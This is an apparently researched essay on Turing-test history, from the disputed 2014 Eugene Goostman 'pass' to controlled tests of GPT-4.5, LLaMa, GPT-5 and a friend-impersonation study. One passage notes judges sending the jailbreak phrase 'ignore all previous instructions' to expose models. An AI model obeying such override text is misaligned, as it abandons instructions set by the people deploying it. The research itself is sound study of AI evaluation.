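The Winograd questions were a better gauge of progress than the Loebner contest because each answer was right or wrong and anyone could give the same questions to later programs. They did not settle whether a program understands what it reads, and they stopped being difficult for programs within a decade. While language models were improving on them, Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize every year from 2016 to 2019.

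## The Reading tests and the claim of a pass in 2014

The Loebner contest never settled on one standard for passing. Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Reading, and his colleague Huma Shah took a standard from Turing's 1950 paper. A program would pass if 30% of judges failed to identify it as a machine after five minutes. They ran three events, and after the third the university announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed.

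| Event | Judges | Pairs of one human and one program | Time for both parties | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading, 2008 | 24 | 60 | 5 minutes | Elbot, 25% |
| Bletchley Park, 2012 | 30 | 60 | 5 minutes | Eugene Goostman, 29% |
| Royal Society, London, 2014 | 30 | 150 | 5 minutes | Eugene Goostman, 33% |

### Reading, 2008

The first event was the 2008 Loebner contest. In the longer paired contests before it, the highest score any judge gave a program had fallen from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. Shah (2009) explains in *2008 Loebner Prize* that she and Warwick thought programs were not ready for such a long comparison, so they cut it to five minutes, the time Turing had mentioned.

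In a preliminary round, more than a hundred judges aged 8 to 64 talked to programs one at a time. One of them, Scott Jensen, told each program that his car was red and then asked what colour it was. In a comment on *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009), he recalls that only Eugene could answer both times he asked. He still thought it was obviously a program, because it failed everything else he asked.

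The final consisted of 96 paired conversations. Each of the five programs appeared beside a human in 12 of them. *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) explains that the other 36 were controls. Without telling the judges, the organisers included pairs of humans and pairs of programs, to check that judges were not automatically labelling one member of each pair a human and the other a program.

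Elbot fooled three of its 12 judges. Eugene fooled one, Will Pavia, a journalist from *The Times*. Pavia later saw the material behind Eugene's replies, which included a file on the novelist Kurt Vonnegut and a list of remarks about the rapper Eminem, according to Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*.

Pavia compared Eugene with a woman who was not a native English speaker, and mistook her for the machine. Shah reports that a judge who compared her with Elbot made the same mistake. She was therefore the hidden human in two of the four conversations in which Elbot or Eugene fooled a judge.

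Some judges overrated their ability to tell the programs from people. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students judged nine of the conversations, then published an article that treated the programs as easy to spot. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, replied that the group had been right in only five tests out of nine.

### Bletchley Park, 2012

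On 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, the team compared two-party and three-party tests at Bletchley Park, with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* that judges called a program human in 8 of 60 pairs (13%) in the three-party test. In the two-party test, judges called a program human in 5 of 30 conversations (17%) and were unsure in two more.

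Counting unsure verdicts as errors gave an error rate of 23% for the two-party test, and the researchers concluded that the paired test was almost twice as hard for programs. They may well be right, but a gap this large would appear by chance at least one time in five even if the two formats were equally hard.

Eugene's own result is less clear. In *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release*, the science writer Simon Singh printed an email in which Shah gives it as 29.17% of 30 judges. That figure is impossible with 30 judges, since eight would be 27% and nine would be 30%, but it matches seven out of 24.

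The number 24 probably comes from dividing 120 places among five programs. The event had 60 pairs of a human and a program, which gave 60 places, and 30 control pairs of two programs, which gave another 60. If the programs shared these places equally, each had 24 paired conversations. The 29% therefore probably includes conversations in which Eugene was competing with another program. A judge who expected to find a human in such a pair had to choose one of the programs, so the figure may overstate Eugene's success.

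Shah also wrote in her email that Eugene fooled 25% of the judges in 2008. In her account from that year, she wrote that Elbot fooled 25% of the judges and Eugene fooled one in 12, or 8%.

### The Royal Society, 2014

The third event took place on 6 and 7 June 2014. Each of the 30 judges chatted with all five programs, each paired with a different hidden human, so 30 judges compared Eugene with 30 humans. This was a better design than Colby's, in which dozens of psychiatrists rated the same few interviews.

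*The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) reports that the judges confirmed by email that they understood every pair contained one human and one machine. They could still mark each party separately on their score sheets as human, machine or unsure. A judge could therefore call both human, which the usual three-party test does not allow.

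The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene had "managed to convince 33% of the human judges" that it was human. Shah told Singh that ten judges had thought they were talking to a human. The verdicts the organisers published a year later support neither statement.

*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints the ten conversations behind the claim and describes each judge's decision. Six judges called Eugene human, and four were unsure. Three others recognised Eugene as a machine but misjudged or were unsure about the person, which leaves 17 of the 30 judges who identified both correctly.

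| Verdict on Eugene | Person called human | Person called machine | Unsure about the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Eugene's fooling rate was therefore 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%. Judges called the people paired with it human 77% of the time. The organisers call 33% the strict figure because they could have claimed 43% by adding the three judges who misjudged only the person. They do not give the stricter count that leaves out undecided judges.

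The score sheets also allow a rough estimate of Eugene's win rate. Three judges rated Eugene more likely to be human than the person, 20 favoured the person, and seven gave both the same verdict. If those seven had been forced to choose and split evenly, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%. Even if all seven had chosen Eugene, it would have been 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

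### Points for saying nothing

By the organisers' count, Elbot scored 27%, JFred 20%, Ultra Hal 13% and Cleverbot 7%. Cleverbot's score came from two judges, one of whom received no replies, apparently because of a technical fault, and marked it "unsure".

In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), the organisers, Warwick and Shah, accept that a program could pass by staying silent, as long as three judges in ten were unsure about it. This comes from their own scoring, though they present it as a quirk of Turing's test. Turing's judge has to say which party is which, so silence would help a program only if the person beside it seemed even less human. Weizenbaum had made much the same point with his joke about the silent typewriter.

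### From a prediction to a pass mark

Turing had predicted that by 2000 judges would be right at most 70% of the time. Warwick and Shah reasoned that judges would then be wrong at least 30% of the time, and they made 30% the pass mark. They counted any verdict other than "machine" as wrong.

They concede that the sentence reads more like a prediction, but argue that Turing gives numbers for the game nowhere else. They also cite his 1952 broadcast, in which he said that a machine would pass only if it took in "a considerable portion of a jury". This reasonably supports a pass mark based on the share of judges deceived, but not 30% in particular. It also counts against including unsure judges in that share, since they have not been deceived.

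Shah and Warwick had already described deceiving 30% of a panel as Turing's criterion in *From the buzzing in Turing's head to machine intelligence contests* (2010), so the organisers did not invent the threshold to suit Eugene. In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, they reported that every program in 2008 had missed that threshold.

The main objection is that Turing's paper contains a different standard, the success rate of a man who pretends to be a woman. By that standard, a program that misleads judges 33% of the time passes if they misidentify the man in 20% of such games, but fails if they misidentify him in 45%. Jack Copeland, who reads the paper this way, was one of the critics whom Shah accused of misunderstanding the test.

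The three events included no such games. In 2008 and 2012 the organisers put pairs of humans in front of judges, but those people did not have to pretend anything. So nobody knows whether the 30% mark was too low or too high.

There was also disagreement about how long the conversations should last. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman thought Turing might have meant five minutes with each party. Warwick and Shah call this a fairly minor matter, but write that fooling a judge for twenty minutes would be extremely difficult for the programs of the time.

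### The margin on ten out of thirty

Even on the organisers' count, the margin was the smallest possible. The threshold in the press release was more than 30% of the 30 judges, so nine would have been too few and ten was the minimum. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%. A program with a 25% chance of escaping identification by each judge would still reach ten about one time in five.

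Eugene had the highest score of the five programs, which together scored 30 out of 150, or 20%. If all five had been equally good, with a true rate of 20%, at least one would have scored at least ten out of 30 in roughly a quarter of such events. They probably were not equally good, but the highest of several scores tends to overstate the ability of the program that gets it.

Warwick and Shah see steady improvement in the best program from 2008 to 2014. They base this on results of 3 of 12, probably 7 of 24, and 10 of 30, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

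### A boy from Odessa

Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues began work on Eugene in 2001. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who had a guinea pig. Veselov said in the press release that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

The persona also provided an excuse for the programmers' English. Veselov and his co-author Eugene Demchenko, both Russian speakers, found culture the hardest part of writing for an English-language test. They had to decide, for instance, what a child would know about Michael Jackson's trial.

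Warwick and Shah point out that Eugene seldom described its character in the ten conversations. It gave its age in one and mentioned Ukraine in two. But four of the six judges who called it human thought it was a non-native speaker of English, and two of those four thought it was a teenager. The organisers had warned judges that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers, and the score sheet asked about age and native language whenever a judge chose "human".

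One judge told Eugene, "I live in a prison of abstractions". Eugene asked to hear more about Prison, saying it liked to learn about different places. The program had probably matched "I live in" and treated the next words as the name of a town. The judge decided that Eugene was a teenage boy with imperfect English and that the man in the other window was a machine.

Eugene also used up the judges' time by asking about their jobs or homes in all ten conversations, often with the words "I forgot to ask you where you are from". Each judge sent it only four to nine messages.

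Eugene sometimes scolded the judges. When one typed "greeting!", Eugene replied "Calm down, please" one second later. Few people could read and type that fast, but the judge apologised for the misspelling and later marked Eugene "unsure".

### People taken for machines

When a judge mistakes a hidden human for a machine, the team calls it the "confederate effect", which it studied at length. Warwick and Shah report in *Intelligent Agents* that Warwick himself was a hidden human in 2012, and that none of his six judges called him human. When one judge typed "I'm good", Warwick replied with a reference to *The Good Life*, an old British television comedy about a couple named Good. The judge did not know the programme and decided that Warwick was definitely a machine.

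Warwick and Shah blame short answers, unshared knowledge and humour for judges mistaking people for machines. In 2014, a judge asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied that she had as many left hands as right. The judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Yet in 2012, another person claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, and the judge correctly took the joke as a sign of a human. Warwick and Shah looked for reasons after they knew the verdicts, so their explanations are guesses until somebody runs tests that vary one feature at a time.

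The organisers' instructions may have caused some of the errors. They asked hidden humans to be themselves but keep their identities private. In 2012 one person told a judge "I do not have a name", and the judge called them a machine. In 2014 another said twice that they did not know their name. The judge marked that person as a machine, and JFred, the program in the other window, as a man who was probably American. Brian Christian, by contrast, had won his Loebner award by being open about himself.

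Shah recalls on a Cambridge University Press blog that judges who learn of their mistakes often ask whether the humans were told to act like machines. The humans were not, but an instruction to withhold personal information can have a similar effect.

These errors change what a fooling rate means. Eugene's 20% should be compared with the 77% for the people tested alongside it, not with 100%. In a paired test, an unconvincing person can also raise the program's score directly, because a judge who has decided that one party is a machine expects the other to be human.

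The 2014 verdicts fit this explanation. Three of the five judges who took the person for a machine failed to identify Eugene as a machine, compared with six of the 23 who recognised the person. Five judges are too few to measure the effect, but the 2012 results also fit the explanation. In four of the eight pairs in which a program passed as human, the judge called the person a machine.

### The reaction to the announcement

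Warwick expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He argued in the press release that the 2014 event was different because of its size, its independent adjudicator and its unrestricted conversations. The requirement for unrestricted conversations rules out Joseph Weintraub's program, which half the judges called human in 1991.

At a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011, 30 judges and an audience reportedly judged Cleverbot human in 59.3% of 1,334 votes. The audience members watched the same conversations, so the total is weaker evidence than 1,334 independent verdicts would be. Three years later, judges at the Royal Society failed to identify Cleverbot as a machine only 7% of the time. Both the version of the program and the test conditions differed between the two events.

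Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, denied that any program had passed, arguing that machines were still far from human-level intelligence (Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). Warwick and Shah replied that Turing never described the game as a test of human-level intelligence, and that passing it shows only an ability to communicate.

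That defence is hard to reconcile with the press release, which called the result "an historic milestone in artificial intelligence". Singh complained to the university that such phrases had misled the press. Its head of news, Charles Heymann, answered that experts disagreed about whether the test had a pass mark, although the press release had stated the 30% rule as a fact. The university stood by the announcement and made one correction, changing its description of Eugene from a supercomputer to a "computer programme".

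## How language models came to pass controlled tests

The programs at the Royal Society in 2014 built most of their replies from stored sentences. A large language model composes its replies a word or so at a time. Before the conversation starts, an experimenter gives the model written instructions, called a prompt, which can include a character to play.

In 2023 more than 1.5 million people tried to recognise language models in Human or Not?, an online game of two-minute chats. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) that players spotted the bots 60% of the time and were fooled the other 40%. But players could also pretend to be bots, so the game is only a rough guide to how well people spot bots when every human wants to be recognised as human.

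### GPT-4 in two-party tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran more careful two-party tests. In 2023 they opened a test to the public and tried many prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen 2023). A year later, they recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen 2024). About 100 of them played the hidden human, and the other 400 each judged one five-minute conversation.

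| Hidden party | Called human, 2023 | Called human, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

GPT-4's best prompt was picked from many, so luck may account for part of its score, but GPT-4 did at least as well in 2024 with new judges and a slightly altered version of that prompt. The score of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 20% to 50%, most likely because it was now using instructions adapted from GPT-4's best prompt. The judges had probably not become more trusting, since the scores for people and for ELIZA hardly changed.

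Before the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen decided that GPT-4 would pass if its fooling rate was not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's was. Both conditions held. Still, judges called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4. If half the hidden parties had been people and half GPT-4, judges would have correctly identified 67% of the people and 46% of the machines, or 56.5% overall. That is slightly better than chance, but GPT-4's 54% fooling rate alone does not show this. GPT-4o, a later model, had a fooling rate of 77% in a follow-up with the same kind of test.

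### A person and a model side by side

Jones and Bergen then moved to the three-party test. They recruited 126 undergraduates from their university and 158 people from Prolific, who played 1,023 games in total. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human.

The judge saw two chat windows on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, judges said which party they thought was human and why, and how confident they were. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so a judge had about four chances to question each party.

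The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA. They gave the language models one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. They also included the rules, recent news, and facts the other participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. In the persona prompt, they added instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture.

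| Machine and prompt | Games | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 247 | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 123 | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 141 | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 125 | 25% | 17% | 21% |

The evidence for GPT-4.5 with a persona is strong. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined win rate was about 67% to 78%. Unlike Colby's argument for PARRY, this evidence doesn't rely on the absence of a difference.

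The result for LLaMa is weaker than its 56% suggests, because that figure averages two groups that disagreed. The Prolific group judged the model human 65% of the time and the undergraduates 45%, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 400. The confidence interval for the undergraduates runs from about 36% to 55%, so students in general might identify the model correctly more than 60% of the time. All six machines fooled the undergraduates less often than the Prolific group. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because students could ask one another about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus.

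GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% also calls the word "indistinguishable" into question, because judges who reversed every verdict on it would have been right 73% of the time. Its replies therefore did differ in some way from the people's. Jones and Bergen accept this and explain it by saying that judges compare each party with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit the idea of a person better than many real people do.

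### What ELIZA's score rules out

ELIZA's win rate of 23% shows that many judges were paying attention, but many others may have been guessing. If every attentive judge recognised ELIZA and the rest guessed, the guessers would have chosen ELIZA half the time, so 46% of the verdicts would have been guesses. That is a worst case, because some judges had reasons for choosing ELIZA. One wrote that an AI would not be so rude.

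Guessing pulls every machine's win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. If 46% of those verdicts were guesses too, the attentive judges must have picked GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time. But guessing would raise a weaker machine's win rate. With the same share of guesses, a machine that attentive judges picked in 30% of games would score 39%, close to what the models achieved with the plain prompt.

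ELIZA also did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable model. This is less surprising given that by 2024 people knew how chatbots such as ChatGPT usually write, and ELIZA doesn't write like that. Its score shows that judges could catch one kind of weak machine, but not that they were measuring how capable a machine was.

### What the persona did

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the plain prompt and 73% with the persona. Chatbot programmers had relied on characters since PARRY. *A Rigorous Turing Test* compares Eugene Goostman with the prompt used in the 2024 two-party test, which instructed GPT-4 to be young and "kind of sassy", to admit that it did not know much, and to be bad at maths.

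GPT-4's persona resembled Eugene's, but it stopped the model from answering far more than a typical person could, whereas Eugene's age excused what the program could not answer. In the three-party test, judges were especially likely to be right when they chose a party as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge. Some judges had reasoned similarly in 1991, when they took Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert, for a computer because she knew so much.

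Jones and Bergen say that a pass counts even if it depends on the prompt, since every program needs instructions of some kind, such as ELIZA's script. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. They concede that the models failed to work out how to seem human when given only the task.

In a three-party game, a chatbot cannot win just by adopting a persona that excuses its mistakes, because the judge can compare it with a real person. But nobody had coached the human participants, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The participants also had no prize to compete for, unlike Brian Christian at the Loebner contest.

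### Which questions worked

Judges in the three-party test made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They asked the kind of questions Turing had imagined, about knowledge or reasoning, in only 12%.

The most accurate judges typed nonsense, hit keys at random, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Joseph Weintraub had suggested gibberish for exposing his own program in 1991. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about how it feels to be in love or to have the wind on one's face.

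In the 2024 two-party test, by contrast, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with 78% for those who asked about logic or maths and 80% for those who accused the other party of being an AI. These figures don't prove that any of these approaches helps judges answer correctly. A judge may make an accusation because the answer is already obvious, and the few judges who try a jailbreak may be good at spotting machines anyway. An experimenter could settle this by telling randomly chosen judges which approach to use.

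A commenter on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had tried the game and doubted that a model could pass as human when asked simple counting questions. Such questions may expose a model that makes an error no person would make, but they are less useful against a model playing a persona who is bad at maths and annoyed to be asked.

### Three times as long

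Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit because five minutes, shared between two parties, is not much time. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games and could not stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. A typical conversation now contained 22 messages.

| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes (Prolific) | Win rate, 15 minutes |
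|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed, and GPT-5's result was borderline significantly better than the people's. *A Rigorous Turing Test* objects that the win rates had moved closer to 50%, and raises the question of whether more time would push them below it. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 cannot answer this because they are different models. LLaMa and ELIZA are a better guide because they took part in both tests, and each lost about ten points. Either drop could be chance, with odds of roughly one in ten, but together they suggest that time helps judges somewhat. But judges in the longer test who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the rest.

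### The test that GPT-4 failed

*A Rigorous Turing Test*, by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reported nearly the opposite result. The researchers tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. A judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. There was no time limit. Once decided, the judge labeled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN" with sticky notes. In 37 games, 36 judges were right. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 3%, and the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval was about 14%.

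The researchers also staged the game between a man and a woman, which the organisers at Reading had left out. Judges identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. By Turing's standard, GPT-4-Turbo needed to do about as well as the men, and it fell far short. For these judges, the 30% pass mark used at Reading would have been much too low. The win rates of GPT-5 and LLaMa in the 15-minute test are close to 57%, and GPT-4.5's is higher, but those tests used different judges, who might have been better or worse at telling men from women.

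The Canterbury team suspects that computers passed other tests because the time limits were short. Its judges took 14 minutes on average to identify the computer. But LLaMa and GPT-5 passed 15-minute tests, and the few Canterbury judges who decided within five minutes were all correct. The team's own analysis found no effect of duration, but it was very unlikely to detect one because the judges made only one mistake.

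The prompt seems a more likely cause. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to pose as a Canterbury student, write in formal language, and make frequent grammatical errors, which is a strange way to imitate a student chatting. Jones and Bergen had doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing its prompt, and GPT-4o, with no persona, had won only 21% of its games even when they lasted five minutes.

The judges differed as well. Each played once, after practising with the software. Nearly all came from the university where the model claimed to study, so they could ask about the campus, as the students in San Diego had done. Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) reported a similar outcome: judges were correct in nine of ten seven-minute games. Running the slang-using persona under the Canterbury procedure would show how much of the gap is due to the prompt.

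### Would these models have won the silver medal?

The Loebner hosts changed the requirements for the silver medal several times, but a program generally had to fool about half the judges. Their contests differed from the recent experiments in several ways.

| Test | Judges | Time for both parties | Verdicts on the machine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner final, 2011 | 4 adults | 25 minutes | 4 per program | 0% for all four programs |
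| Jones and Bergen, first test | Students and Prolific workers | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% (GPT-4.5) |
| Jones and Bergen, longer test | Prolific workers | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% (GPT-5) |
| *A Rigorous Turing Test* | University members, no computer scientists or philosophers | No limit | 37 | 3% (GPT-4-Turbo) |

The medal depended heavily on luck because so few verdicts decided it. The 2006 rules required a program to win with two of the four judges. A program with GPT-5's 59% win rate would earn the medal about 81% of the time under those rules, and ELIZA, with a 17% win rate, would earn it about 13% of the time.

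That calculation assumes that Loebner judges were as easy to fool as people on Prolific, but they were probably harder to fool. If each 2011 finalist had had only ELIZA's 17% chance of fooling a judge, the judges would have got all 16 rounds right about one time in 20, and the finalists were presumably better than ELIZA. The contest allowed more time, and its hidden humans were competing for an award. Jones and Bergen (2024) call the Loebner judges experts, but the organisers chose laypeople in 1991 and journalists in some later years, so expertise probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5 would have had a good chance of winning the silver medal, though perhaps less than 81%.

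### Newer models and better-informed judges

GPT-5 seems to be the newest model that people have questioned in a controlled three-party test. Researchers have tested later models without human judges. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), for example, used nine language models as participants, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,916 people to judge 37 AI systems in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, but conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included describing images and estimating colours.

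Other researchers have asked whether a better judge could still tell people from models. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave newer AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and had them decide which conversation in each pair was with a person. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. GPT-5.5 was right in 76%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, in 89%.

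The persona also made the newer language models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% when the hidden model had no persona to 59% when it had one, and the human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. The persona did not affect GPTZero, because it looks for statistical patterns in word choice. But GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas both language models identified it every time. Hager and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen text by the older ones during training, which could have helped them recognize it.

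So the transcripts contained evidence that the people in the room had missed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found the same with written answers instead of live chat. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and more than 3,800 judges saw a human answer next to a model's. The judges recognised GPT-5's answers less often than GPT-4's, but still more often than chance. GPT-5 was a much better judge than people were. A simple statistical formula based on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation picked out GPT-5's answers about 93% of the time.

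Human experts might learn to use such clues, but the evidence on whether knowledge helps is mixed. People who knew more about language models did better in the 2023 test, as did those who had played more games. In the 2024 and 2026 tests, self-reported knowledge made no consistent difference. The study by Di Maio and colleagues came closest to using a panel of specialists, since 13 of its 17 participants worked or studied in computing. Each participant joined three-minute group chats of four parties and then said which of the others were human.

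The computing group was 73% accurate. Only four participants came from other fields, too few for a comparison. The models were small and anyone can download them, but half of the parties that participants called human were programs. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology and paying judges for correct verdicts. No such three-party test appears to have been published.

### A bet on two hours

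In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on a much longer test. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The winner chooses a charity to receive the stake, which is $20,000 according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories. The judges then say whether each candidate is human or machine, and rank the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

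- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is demanding, because even a computer that imitated people perfectly would fail it almost half the time, before the judges' other verdicts were counted. If the judges could only rank the four candidates at random, the computer's median rank would be 3 or 4 half of the time, which is always enough. A median of 2 is occasionally enough, so the computer would meet the condition in about 56% of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session, but they leave the details to a committee and do not specify how many trials the computer must pass.

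A two-hour interview with one party is 16 times as long as a judge had for each party in the 15-minute test. At the pace of those games, it would run to about 350 messages. Current models can take in much more text than that at once, so the computer could still use what it said at the start. But repeated phrases or a persona that never develops might be harder to hide.

Kurzweil declined to claim victory in his bet when Reading announced its pass in 2014. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, notes in *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* that he expected a long period of disputed claims. The bet still has three years to run.

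### Passing as one particular person

In all these tests, the machine could pose as anyone. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) proposed a harder task, the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats with two parties who both claim to be the same friend of the judge, but one is an impersonator. They have up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Judges may not ask private questions, such as what they gave the friend for a birthday, because the answer would reveal which party is the friend.

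The researchers began with ten groups of three people who knew one another. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not reliably better than guessing. This suggests that even friends could be hard to identify from ten minutes of text.

Next they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build an impersonator of the lead author. Its prompt contained his autobiography, the results of a personality test, and a description of how he writes. For each reply, the software also searched 434,085 messages from his private conversations between 2013 and 2024 and added the 50 most relevant passages to the prompt. The system then waited and typed at human speed.

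Twenty of the author's friends took part. Like the psychiatrists who first interviewed PARRY, they did not know that a program was involved.

| Who claimed to be the author | Rounds | Judges chose |
|---|---|---|
| The system and one of his friends | 10 | The system 7 times, the friend 3 times |
| The author and the system | 20 | The author 13 times, the system 7 times |

The system may imitate the author better than his friends do, but less convincingly than he answers as himself. Neither result differs significantly from guessing. In the second comparison, the system's true win rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The author was also answering two judges at once, which may have made his answers less typical of him. The study imitated one person and used a model that Google has since retired, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat the results as a trial of the method.

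At the end, the researchers asked whether any of the players might have been an AI, and six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Exaggeration was the main clue. The system used too many emojis, opened several messages with "Yo bruh", and started a conversation with a catchphrase that the author saves for the end. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back, and the friend thought the real man would have.

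The system also made little use of the information it had been given about the author's life. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange but did not respond to it.
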